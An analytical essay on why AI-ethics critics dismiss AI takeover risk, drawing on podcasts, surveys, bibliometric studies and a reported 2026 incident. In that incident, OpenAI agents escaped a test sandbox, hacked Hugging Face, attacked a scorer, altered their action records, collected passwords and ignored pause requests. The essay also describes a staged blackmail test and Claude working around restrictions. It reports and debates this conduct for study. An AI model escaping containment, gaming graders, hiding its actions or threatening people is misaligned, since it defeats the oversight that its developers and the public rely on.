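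Critics also add up separate risks when they describe harms they accept. Bender and Hanna's 2023 list of existing harms didn't depend on a single sequence of events, so a reader who doubted one item would still have the others to worry about. Multiplying the probabilities of each step does little to weaken such a list, because a step that has already been observed has a probability of one.

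## Whether the line follows the attribution of agency to machines

Bender, Hanna and Gebru have kept the same view of existential risk while the evidence about AI systems has changed, so they may be judging risks by who does the harm as well as by evidence and causal mechanism. On this hypothesis, critics accept a risk in which a person or institution acts through AI, such as a police force using facial recognition, and reject one in which the AI itself is the actor.

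Bender and Hanna (2026) seem to take the threat from powerful people with bad intentions seriously, but not the threat from powerful machines. In their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, they mocked a panel Sanders had hosted on AI's existential threat, and they introduced their guest, Nathalie Maréchal, as an advocate for democracy and human rights "in the age of technofascism".

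| Risk | Who does the harm | What the hypothesis predicts | What critics say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | Governments and companies | Accept | Those who discuss it accept it |
| Attacks on AI products | Hackers | Accept | Narayanan and Kapoor accept it |
| Biological misuse | A person or small group | Accept | Marcus accepts it, but Khlaaf and colleagues call it hypothetical |
| AI-assisted hacking | Hackers | Accept | Narayanan and Kapoor accept it, but Bender called warnings about it unsubstantiated |
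| Autonomous weapons | An army, through a machine that picks the target | Unclear | Those who discuss it accept it |
| Takeover | AI | Reject | Almost all reject it for now |
| Extinction caused by AI itself | AI | Reject | Bender, Hanna and Gebru reject it, but Torres fears it if anyone builds a superintelligence |

The hypothesis predicts what critics reject better than what they accept. The actor in a biological attack is a person, yet Khlaaf, West and Whittaker thought the subject a distraction. They may care less about whether the actor is human than about whether it is a powerful institution, such as an army or a large company, rather than a lone attacker with a laboratory.

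Torres is an exception in the other direction. Torres compares a machine that itself kills people to people who destroy ant colonies to build roads, and finds the scenario entirely believable.

### Who answers for an autonomous weapon

Critics campaign against autonomous weapons, which pick their own targets, so they don't dismiss a risk as science fiction just because a machine is the actor. Most of them still include people in their accounts of the risk, as Khlaaf does when she holds the designers and deployers responsible.

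Robert Sparrow's argument fits the hypothesis badly. He argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a killing by an autonomous weapon, and he treated this as a reason to oppose such weapons, not to doubt that they could exist. He took the risk seriously partly because the machine had replaced the human actor.

A weaker hypothesis is therefore needed, that critics may accept a risk when they can name someone who should be held responsible for it, even if a machine makes the final choice. But companies build and train every advanced AI system, so they could be blamed for a takeover too. A critic could accept takeover as industrial negligence on an enormous scale. Marcus came close to this in 2025, when a reckless owner, rather than a malicious machine, led him to raise his estimate of the chance of extinction.

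### No intentions, and no excuses

One reason critics give for refusing to treat AI as an actor is that models have no intentions. In Bender and Hanna's podcast episode *About That 'Dangerous Capabilities' Fanfiction* (2024), Bender and the researcher Ali Alkhatib discussed a Google DeepMind document about whether language models might intentionally deceive people, and dismissed it as bad science. People outside AI ethics also hold this view. Daniel Hulme, who runs an AI safety company, told Live Science that "models don't have intent; humans have the intent" (*No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*).

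Their other reason is that talk of machine intentions lets companies escape blame. Eryk Salvaggio, the artist and researcher who wrote about Musk's "AI coup", uses the phrase "the system from nowhere" for discussions of AI that leave out the people who designed it.

The argument about blame can hold even if models have intentions. A dog has wants, but if its owner leaves the gate open and it bites a neighbour, the neighbour can still blame the owner. Employees have minds, and courts in many countries still make employers pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work. A company that said its model had decided by itself to break into a bank might be right about the model and still be dodging responsibility. Critics who care mainly about accountability therefore don't need to show that models lack intentions.

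But people can know whom to blame for an accident without knowing how bad the next one could be. For example, a dam that fails because its owner skimped on repairs still floods the valley.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment that was meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. On 21 July, it said they had been trying to cheat on the test, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*. Many headlines said the models had "gone rogue".

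Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to the word the next day. According to Common Dreams, she wrote that people who talked of "rogue" AI or a "loss of human control" could not tell autonomy from a faulty reward function in a system carrying out its assigned task. In an interview that the AI Now Institute quotes, she said OpenAI had neglected "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident. She said that crediting the models with autonomy or intent was a "convenient framing" for the company, because it excused OpenAI and made its products look unstoppable.

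Later reports support her complaint about the engineering. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's own investigation, which found that the company did not know about the break-in for about a week and that its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen an agent getting forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what that meant.

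Khlaaf's remark about reward functions is a weaker objection than it sounds, because she and safety researchers may be describing the same fault in different words. A reward function is the rule that scores a model's behaviour in training, and these researchers regard a faulty one as a common cause of misalignment.

Salvaggio accepted more of what the machines had done, but disliked how people described it. In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, he called large groups of agents "stochastic flocks", after the "stochastic parrots" of Bender and Gebru's paper. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. He pointed out that about 95 per cent of them were copies of a single model, and that running one model a thousand times can simply repeat the same mistake.

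Salvaggio chose "flock" because "swarm" and "hivemind" suggest that the group has a mind. Semafor's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) describes the controversy over the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who went much further by calling the agents a "civilization" and nicknaming some of them after figures from ancient Macedonia and Rome. OpenAI's account partly supports Salvaggio, since the agents got in one another's way and some ignored requests to pause. But they also divided up the work and offered one another help, so they could coordinate whether or not the group had a mind.

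Salvaggio blamed OpenAI for removing the safeguards, setting tasks that seemed to have no solution and failing to watch what happened. He thought the machines' behaviour was still worth worrying about, but he worried more about "the intelligence that is retreating", meaning the people who build and deploy these systems and then hide behind the results.

Kate Klonick, a law professor, was more interested in what Congress would do. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), she granted that AI safety researchers could plausibly claim vindication, but she rejected "the frame" in which the models were so capable that they fought their way out. She thought OpenAI's apology also worked as an advertisement and called it criti-hype, though she didn't suggest that the company had staged anything.

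The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. Klonick thought the bill addressed the problem of an over-powerful machine, when the evidence pointed to "ordinary firms that cut corners". She wanted independent audits of how companies test and contain their models, mandatory incident reports, and liability for harm to outsiders. She slightly overstates the contrast, because the bill would also require companies to report incidents. But she is right that a company can't switch off a system in time if it takes a week to notice that anything is wrong.

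The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport was the most reassuring. He called malicious intent a "nonsensical notion" for language models because of their "static architecture". He argued that OpenAI had set these systems up to hack into servers, so nobody had discovered a devious new ability. He blamed the company's "sloppiness", and cited a Financial Times report that people had warned OpenAI about the risk of a "breakaway hacking incident".

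Newport's evidence doesn't support his reassurance very well. He told readers outside cybersecurity that there was "not much to personally worry about", but he also thought that language models make unpredictable plans and that a leading company had become reckless with them. Both are reasons to expect another incident. The models' static architecture is weak support too. These agents left messages that changed what other agents did, even though the numbers inside a model may stay fixed while it works.

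### What investigators found in August

Most early commentators believed that the models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that the AI "was asked to do something, and it did it". The social scientist Hannes Cools said in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that the system had followed specific instructions, and that treating it like a person deflected criticism from the company.

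The story changed on 26 August, when OpenAI and two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their investigations. METR and Redwood studied one week of the agents' activity and found that the agents could already produce the answers without solving the problems properly, Forlini reports. The agents expected the automated scorer to catch them, so about 700 of them joined an attack meant mainly to learn how the scorer worked and then trick it. They also worked on altering the records of their actions.

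These findings make it hard to say that the models just did as they were told. The test instructions were to find solutions by the intended method, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a collection of reactions by Scott Alexander. OpenAI left the prompt out of its report, so nobody outside the company can check exactly what its researchers asked for.

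OpenAI also published some of the agents' written reasoning. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and potentially outside what the task allowed. Alexander would probably take this as a sign that the agent knew it was breaking the rules. Salvaggio would answer that the model was producing the kind of text that had led to rewards in training, and that there is no separate thinker behind it. Under either interpretation, the agent returned to its goal after writing about the limit.

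The attack also gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around. They were persistent and skilled but had misunderstood their situation. That mistake makes them seem little like a superintelligence, but it did not make Hugging Face any safer.

### Denial or a warning

Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thought many people were refusing to face what had happened. In *A big week for AI denialism*, published in Platformer the week after OpenAI's disclosure, he answered three arguments from readers: that the attack was a marketing stunt, that machines without agency are nothing to worry about, and that the models had merely copied stories in their training data. He described each argument as an invitation to stop thinking about AI.

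Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* replied that Newton had singled out pseudonymous users of the social network Bluesky, none of them experts. This is fair, but the marketing theory had spread beyond Bluesky. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* criticised Hedvig Kjellström, a robotics professor in Stockholm, for suggesting to a Swedish newspaper that the incident might have been a publicity stunt. The theory is hard to believe, since Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before OpenAI came forward, and OpenAI then delayed some of its most important training runs.

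Newton's charge doesn't fit the better-known critics. Khlaaf, Salvaggio and Klonick all accept that the attack happened, and they want OpenAI held accountable for it. Newport comes closest to what Newton describes, because he tells most people not to worry. Newton also accepts the critics' main point, that AI companies are responsible for what their models do, but he adds that the models are "not fully under the control of their makers". Khlaaf would dispute only the second claim, since she thinks ordinary engineering would have kept the models under control.

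Many people who work on AI safety saw the attack as a warning. Common Dreams reported that Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called it a "quintessential warning shot". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute stressed that no human attacker had used the AI: "The AI itself was the attacker." OpenAI later also called it a "warning shot", though that won't reassure people who suspect the company of advertising.

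Astral Codex Ten quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, some of whose acquaintances were saying that the attack proved current methods of making models behave well don't work. Shlegeris suspected that OpenAI had not applied those methods to some of the models involved, in which case the attack was little evidence of whether the methods work. He feared that people worried about misalignment would overclaim and then look foolish.

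The two sides agree on more than their wording suggests. Neither side thinks a person ordered the attack. Salvaggio says this, and Dillingham, who works for a think tank, wrote in *Control Failure* that "no one was directing" the models. They also widely agree that the monitoring failed. Stephen Casper, a public policy professor at Harvard, told Scientific American that the test was "not particularly well monitored". Marcus Hutchins, quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, complained that OpenAI had not watched its models closely enough to shut them down.

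They disagree about intent, wording and blame. The disagreement over the word "rogue" is mostly about its definition. Woodward wouldn't use it because the system was pursuing the task OpenAI had set. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, would use it because the system had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended, though he didn't claim that it had developed malicious goals of its own. The disagreement over blame matters more, since a legislator who blames the machine will want an off switch, while one who blames the company will want audits and lawsuits.

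### Misbehaving and going rogue

Alexander's *The Hugging Face Incident*, in Astral Codex Ten, describes a distinction suggested by the policy analyst Samuel Hammond that would clear up some of this confusion. Under it, an AI is misbehaving if it breaks rules in pursuit of a task, and rogue if it has escaped from its developer's servers and is acting to evade human control.

By this definition the OpenAI agents misbehaved. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) does call them rogue, but adds that the models' weights never left OpenAI's computers, so as a last resort somebody could have found the machines and switched them off. The August findings make the distinction slightly less clear, because the agents hid some of what they did. But they hid it from a scoring program to pass a test, and there is no sign they were trying to avoid being switched off.

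In October 2026 Anthropic reported that, during tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the company said, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This is also misbehaviour in Hammond's sense.

Hammond's distinction could help the critics, who have seldom said what kind of incident would change their minds about takeover. Under his definition, a reasonable candidate would be a system copying itself to computers its developer doesn't control and then working to stay there. Waiting for such an incident would be risky, though, because by then nobody could simply shut the system down.

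### Harm without a mind

Safety researchers usually answer the claim that models lack intentions by saying that the danger requires only goal-directed behaviour, of the kind a chess program shows. Such a system doesn't need feelings to treat a locked door as an obstacle to its goal, and it will do so unless something in its training or surroundings makes it stop.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a related point about chess computers in 1971. The best way to predict a good chess program's next move is to assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and will choose accordingly. People can use this method, which he called the intentional stance, without deciding whether the machine has any experience. Players who refused to use it because they believed a program can't really want anything would predict its moves less accurately and lose more games.

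Haggstrom made the same reply to Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor who had told Live Science that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". Buckley compared them to a dog told to fetch a ball when someone has left the garden gate open. If the nearest ball is in the park, the dog will go there, and nobody would call it rogue. Haggstrom agreed with him about the facts but found the conclusion misleading. The paperclip maximiser doesn't develop its own agenda either, since it only pursues the goal it was given. He argued that if such a machine doesn't count as rogue, then it isn't reassuring to hear that an AI hasn't gone rogue.

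Alexander made the same comparison and argued that the story still applies to language models. Companies wanted agents that could finish long tasks, so they began rewarding models for success, which he said teaches a model to pursue success itself, sometimes in ways nobody intended.

Salvaggio's account of training is nearly the same as Alexander's. He says engineers give a model questions with checkable answers and reward whatever text leads to those answers, until it searches for a "flag" even when there isn't one. Alexander describes the model as having a goal, while Salvaggio describes it as a pinball machine for words. They would probably still make similar predictions about what the next model will do if OpenAI gives it an impossible task and plenty of time.

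A critic can still object that the agents' goal was narrow. They wanted a good test score, in whatever sense they wanted anything, and that is far less than power over a country. This is a sound objection to treating the break-in as a small takeover. But OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and begun collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group, which weakens the objection a little. This behavior resembles the power-gathering step in the takeover argument, although it lasted only days.

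The reply therefore refutes one argument against takeover, that machines without intentions can't act against people's wishes. It doesn't show that a takeover is likely, and it doesn't answer the argument about blame. Khlaaf can accept the reply and still say that competent engineers would have contained the agents. She would then be relying on the claim that people can notice and stop a dangerous system, which can be tested against further incidents, unlike a claim about minds.

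Some critics already accept the reply. Melanie Mitchell worries about a system with access to someone's bank account, and Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned about deception. Neither concern depends on whether the system intends what it does.

### Tools and agents in a survey of experts

AI experts also disagree about whether AI is a tool or an agent. Severin Field surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that their answers formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals or drives of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry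 about catastrophe.

Neither view dominated. About 37 per cent of respondents agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, 35 per cent that people can always turn them off, and 51 per cent that self-preservation drives will emerge. Two experts sounded very much like the critics when answering an open question about misconceptions. One wrote that the pressing risk was not evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". The other thought people were wrong to expect catastrophe from rogue AI instead of from slow harms to society, such as autonomous weapons that lead to more military confrontation.

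Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Of the experts, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that power and survival help with almost any goal. Among those who knew the term well, 29 per cent thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject, so their worry could explain why they know the term. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5 per cent of the differences in the other.

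In his survey, Field gave each participant one of four short texts: three warnings about dangerous technology and an ordinary news article about AI. None of the texts clearly changed people's views. Only about one in ten of the people he contacted replied. Safety researchers made up 9 per cent of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

The hypothesis about agency fits these experts fairly well, since those who regard AI as a tool worry less about catastrophe. But the experts in Field's tool cluster also tended to want artificial general intelligence soon. Khlaaf and Salvaggio also deny that AI has a mind of its own, but this doesn't make them keener on the technology, because they don't trust the companies that build it.

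## Whether camp identity explains which risks are rejected

Khlaaf and Salvaggio distrust AI companies, as most of the critics do. People who distrust a group may come to reject a risk because that group warns about it. On this explanation, AI ethics and AI safety are rival camps, and a critic's view of takeover or extinction is partly a way to show which camp they belong to.

### How scientists keep rivals out

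In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists persuade the public that a rival isn't doing science. They pick out certain features of science, such as its experiments or its usefulness, and point out that the rival lacks them. Gieryn called this boundary-work.

One of his examples is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London when British scientists had little money and few jobs. Tyndall's rivals included the clergy, who took credit when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid after a national day of prayer. Tyndall encouraged a proposal to have the whole country pray for one hospital and see whether fewer of its patients died. When he argued with churchmen, he described science as practical and based on observation. But many Britons believed self-taught mechanics had built the steam engine without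 help from scientists. When Tyndall compared scientists with mechanics, he described science as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake, like reading Homer.

Science is both practical and theoretical, so Tyndall could choose whichever description helped him without saying anything false, and Gieryn did not accuse him of bad faith. Gieryn thought people do this kind of boundary-work when they want to take over a rival's field, push a rival out of their own, or escape blame and outside control. Finding boundary-work in a dispute therefore shows that people are competing for authority, but it doesn't show that either side is wrong.

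The term "artificial intelligence" may be an example. Bender writes that John McCarthy and his colleagues, who used it in 1955 to raise money for a summer project, wanted a name that would set their work apart from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's cybernetics.

### The critics' boundaries

Calling a warning science fiction puts the person who gives it outside science. In a 2024 episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast, Bender called a Google DeepMind preprint on dangerous capabilities a "paper shaped artifact". She said the researchers belonged to a separate network of people who cite one another and occasionally mis-cite "the real work". She also complained that a table summarised the results with filled-in circles instead of numbers. Her guest, Ali Alkhatib, objected that they had set aside misuse that depends heavily on context, and compared them to a surgeon who dislikes bodily fluids.

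Bender wanted numbers, while Alkhatib wanted social context. Both demands are reasonable, as were Tyndall's two descriptions of science, and a critic can make whichever one an opponent has not met. Bender's complaint that the preprint had avoided peer review is also reasonable, but she had not always applied that standard, since "Stochastic Parrots" cited a technical report on extremist recruitment.

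Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay to describe criticism that repeats a seller's inflated claims. He was complaining about critics of technology in general, and one of his targets was *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary that credited social media companies with enormous power over people's minds. VICE later interviewed him about AI for *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. Critics now mostly use the word against people who fear an AI takeover, but Vinsel has continued to criticise his own side. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* describes his 2024 complaint that progressive academics denounce the harm technology does and then study the latest hyped invention, which hasn't harmed anyone yet.

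The charge of criti-hype is useful when readers can check it by asking whether a criticism still holds if the product is worse than advertised. Buolamwini's objection to armed robots passes this test, since bad software makes them more dangerous. A forecast that AI will eliminate all jobs fails it, as does most of the argument for AI takeover, which depends on very capable machines. But a forecast that fails the test may still be true, since products sometimes work as advertised.

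TESCREAL, the acronym Gebru and Torres use, stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These range from transhumanists' hopes of outgrowing the human body to effective altruists' efforts to do as much good as possible with each dollar. In the paper that DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They thus present what looks like an engineering project as an ideology with a shameful past.

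But they also have an argument that doesn't depend on this history. According to the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can test a system built for a particular job, but nobody can properly test an undefined one such as "AGI" for safety. Many AI safety researchers would agree and see this as a reason to fear such systems. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, replied to another part of the case against these movements. It pointed out that philosophers of every kind, not just longtermists, use repugnant thought experiments to test people's intuitions.

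Bender drew the boundary between the fields most explicitly in a July 2023 blog post. Journalists had asked her about a "schism" between people who fear all-powerful AI and people who document present harms. She replied that a schism divides a group that was once united, and that these two groups had never been united. Whether she is right depends on who is counted in each group. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, who examined the quarrel over the pause letter, describe AI ethics and AI safety as "two overlapping communities".

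### Boundaries on the safety side

AI safety researchers also dismiss the other camp. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes people who call AI ethics researchers "AI capability deniers", or say that the problems they work on aren't technical and don't matter to humanity's long-term future. Like "science fiction", "denier" suggests that the other person doesn't need an answer, in this case because they have refused to look at the facts.

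The name "AI safety" can also exclude people. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that covers any research aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find that safety researchers and organisations often talk as if the field were about catastrophes caused by future systems. This narrower usage leaves out Buolamwini's work on facial recognition, which the simple definition would include, so her work may miss out on money and attention meant for safety.

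### The same claim from different people

If camp identity explains the critics' judgments, they should judge the same claim differently depending on who makes it. Their opinions on one question should predict their opinions on unrelated ones, new evidence should do little to change their views, and they should rebuke anyone who joins the other camp.

On 4 May 2026 Bender and Hanna, with their guest Nathalie Maréchal, played clips from a panel that Senator Sanders had hosted the week before. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher on the panel, said that people regularly destroy the habitats of other species to finish some project, and that superintelligent machines would most likely do the same to people. Torres had made nearly the same argument, using ants and roads as the example. Maréchal responded by citing an essay by Torres on varieties of pro-extinction thinking, and said Krueger sounded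 scared but also "giddy" about extinction, and Bender agreed.

As the camp explanation predicts, Maréchal cited Torres as an authority while mocking an argument that Torres also makes. But Krueger's version of the argument differs from Torres's in an important way, because Krueger thought superintelligence might be about five years off, while Torres doesn't think anyone is close to building it. Bender and Hanna may also disagree with Torres on this point without having said so.

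Other cases count against the prediction. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2015, and none of the critics treats those weapons as fiction for that reason. When the institute published its pause letter, Gebru, Bender and their colleagues accepted its proposal for watermarks while attacking the rest, so they judged at least some of what their opponents wrote on its merits.

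### Opinions that come in bundles

Opinions are bundled if knowing one of a person's views makes it possible to predict the others, even though no argument connects them. Gebru and Torres accuse their opponents of roughly this when they call TESCREAL a bundle. But a person can hold some of the bundled views without the others. Torres, for example, rejects longtermism and still expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone.

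Bender, Hanna and Gebru all reject existential risk, object to the exploitation of data workers, and distrust what companies say about their products. But these opinions are connected, because all three think that companies use talk of AI to gain power and avoid responsibility. A fairer test of camp identity is a question that this belief doesn't settle, such as whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, and Marcus and Khlaaf disagree about that. These shared opinions therefore describe a small circle of critics much better than they describe AI ethics as a whole.

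### New evidence

The podcast's hosts rejected every piece of evidence that Sanders's panel discussed. Max Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, described an experiment in which an AI learned that an executive was about to shut it down, found out from his emails that he was having an affair, and threatened to expose him. Researchers at Anthropic did run this experiment in 2025, using an invented company, and models from several developers wrote similar threats.

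Bender called the blackmail test "interactive fiction" with Claude, in which the model produced words that matched the story. She is right that the researchers staged the scene and that nobody was in danger. But Tegmark pointed out that no one had told the model to blackmail anybody, and calling the exercise fiction doesn't explain why it did. A model connected to a real email account could send the same words.

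An Anthropic co-founder had written that the best score on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, rose from about 2 per cent in late 2023 to 93.9 per cent. Hanna replied that the test doesn't represent real work, and Bender added that the answers might have been in the training data. These are standard objections to any benchmark, but they are weaker against Krueger's claim that companies were using AI to write almost all of their code and had started to automate their research. Hanna asked him for evidence, and METR's assessment of Anthropic provided some that autumn.

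Critics may reject such evidence for reasons other than loyalty to a camp. Bender said in the same episode that she thought superintelligence was "never gonna happen", because of what she believes language models are. Someone sure of that will expect to find a flaw in every test that suggests otherwise. Stubbornness isn't limited to critics, since few people on either side changed their minds in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament.

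### People who cross over

Sanders has long campaigned for workers' rights, so critics thought of him as an ally. At the panel he compared AI to "a runaway train with no brakes" and said losing control of it was "no longer science fiction". Bender and Hanna were dismayed. Maréchal asked of his new position, "Bro, where's your brain?", after praising a press conference Sanders had held with unions of nurses, teachers, flight attendants and car workers.

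This was clearly a rebuke, but people also rebuke an influential ally simply because they think he is wrong. If Bender, Hanna and Maréchal were objecting to Sanders crossing over to the other camp, they should have been harder on him than on people who had always been in it, but they were gentler. Maréchal doubted that Tegmark should be called a scientist, and Bender said of the people behind AI benchmarks that "we need to stop calling these people scientists". Bender has also criticised Narayanan and Kapoor, who, like her, reject the risk of AI takeover.

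They gave some reasons as well as insults. Maréchal pointed out that nobody discussing nuclear weapons thinks the bombs make decisions. Bender objected to Sanders's comparison with nuclear treaties because those are promises about what governments themselves will do, whereas private companies build AI. That objection is weak, since governments have often agreed to control private companies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants.

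Maréchal's comments about alliances are the best evidence for the camp identity explanation. Colleagues at progressive non-profits in Washington had suggested allying with people who fear extinction, because the same policies would help with both groups' concerns. She answered that this was impossible because existential risk is "made up". Her conclusion doesn't follow, because even if the risk is zero, a law on incident reporting could still expose discrimination, and the extra votes would help to pass it. Narayanan, Kapoor and Scott Alexander already agree on such measures, although they disagree about AI takeover.

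Maréchal could reply that an alliance would lend respectability to people she considers deluded, and that they might set the agenda. Hanna cited SB 1047, California's vetoed bill on catastrophic risk, as a case in which the fight over one bill had prevented laws on discrimination and labour, though the state still passed laws on deepfakes.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence might look like a better example of people crossing between camps. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. At Sanders's panel, Tegmark spoke of a "Bernie to Bannon coalition",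 and Hanna responded with "endless screaming".

None of these well-known signatories is an AI ethics critic. The list shows that people from different political parties oppose superintelligence, but it is weak evidence about the divide between the AI ethics and AI safety camps. A critic could sign such a statement without believing that superintelligence is near. Torres, for example, wants a permanent ban.

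### How often researchers confront the other field

Podcasts and open letters may give a misleading picture of the two fields because they attract combative people. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead collected 3,555 research papers published up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers came from that field's two main conferences. Safety has no comparable conference, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers by adding work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection.

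An AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The first measured how directly the paper engaged with the other field's positions, and the second measured how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 3 or 4 as high on each scale, which sorts the papers into four groups.

| How a paper treats the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
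|---|---|---|
| Hardly engages with it or uses its ideas | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Uses its ideas without discussing its positions | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Discusses its positions and combines the two | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Confronts it | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Of the AI ethics and safety papers, 95.4 per cent did not engage with the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, but only 32 papers in total did so.

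Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but their scores can't detect a refusal. A paper on bias in credit scoring may never mention superintelligence simply because it is outside the paper's topic. Their "confrontation" category is also broad. One of their examples is Raji and colleagues' paper on AI that doesn't work, which gives reasons for objecting to fears of losing control, whatever camp its authors belong to.

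A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read the 163 papers that engaged with the other field or used its ideas, and recorded 1,254 stances on particular risks and remedies. About 17 of these (1.36 per cent) contested the risk or remedy, while 71 per cent endorsed it and 26 per cent accepted it with conditions. This suggests that researchers put far more effort into arguing for things than against them. It doesn't show that the two fields accept each other's fears, because a paper that endorses its own field's concerns adds to the 71 per cent. The most common theme, found in about three-quarters of these papers in each field, was whether safety tests show what people claim they show, so researchers in both fields share Hanna's complaint about benchmarks.

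The scores are somewhat unreliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the first model's work by scoring 272 papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found the reasons convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures partly reflect the model's influence. They also checked only 100 of the more than 3,300 papers that the model classed as disengaged, and did not compare the stances the second model assigned with independent human judgments.

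The collection leaves out blogs, social media and forums such as LessWrong, where much of the dispute takes place. Kasirzadeh also works at Google DeepMind, and both authors want the two fields to cooperate.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and a language model to find papers about safety or ethics. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and that about 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the fields.

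Those figures suggest two separate groups, as Bender's objection to the word "schism" implies, although 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. Researchers in any speciality tend to work with each other. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with randomly shuffled versions of it, not with the networks of neighbouring fields, so their results don't show whether ethics and safety are unusually far apart.

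### Other explanations

Groups can also disagree because they learned different ways of judging evidence. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) traces how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together. These ideas spread through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that safety researchers, by building an intellectual world outside universities, left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. A forecaster's 3 per cent estimate is informative to people who learned to reason this way, but may look made up to someone used to peer review.

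Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), describes a related divide between functionalists and constructivists. Functionalists study a model by itself and ask what it can do, while constructivists think its meaning and effects come from the people and institutions around it. Krueger takes a functionalist view when he talks about systems that act for long periods without human oversight. Hanna's reply that he should ask who connects those systems to anything important is constructivist.

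Academic discipline alone doesn't predict who rejects the risk of AI takeover. Bender is a linguist and Hanna a sociologist, but Gebru, Raji, Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists, as are many of the people they disagree with. Critics' standards of evidence predict this better, since they explain why critics object to benchmarks and probability estimates no matter who produces them.

Critics' values explain less than they seem to about which risks they reject. Caring most about people alive today is a reason to put wrongful arrests ahead of extinction in the far future, but it isn't a reason to think extinction is impossible.

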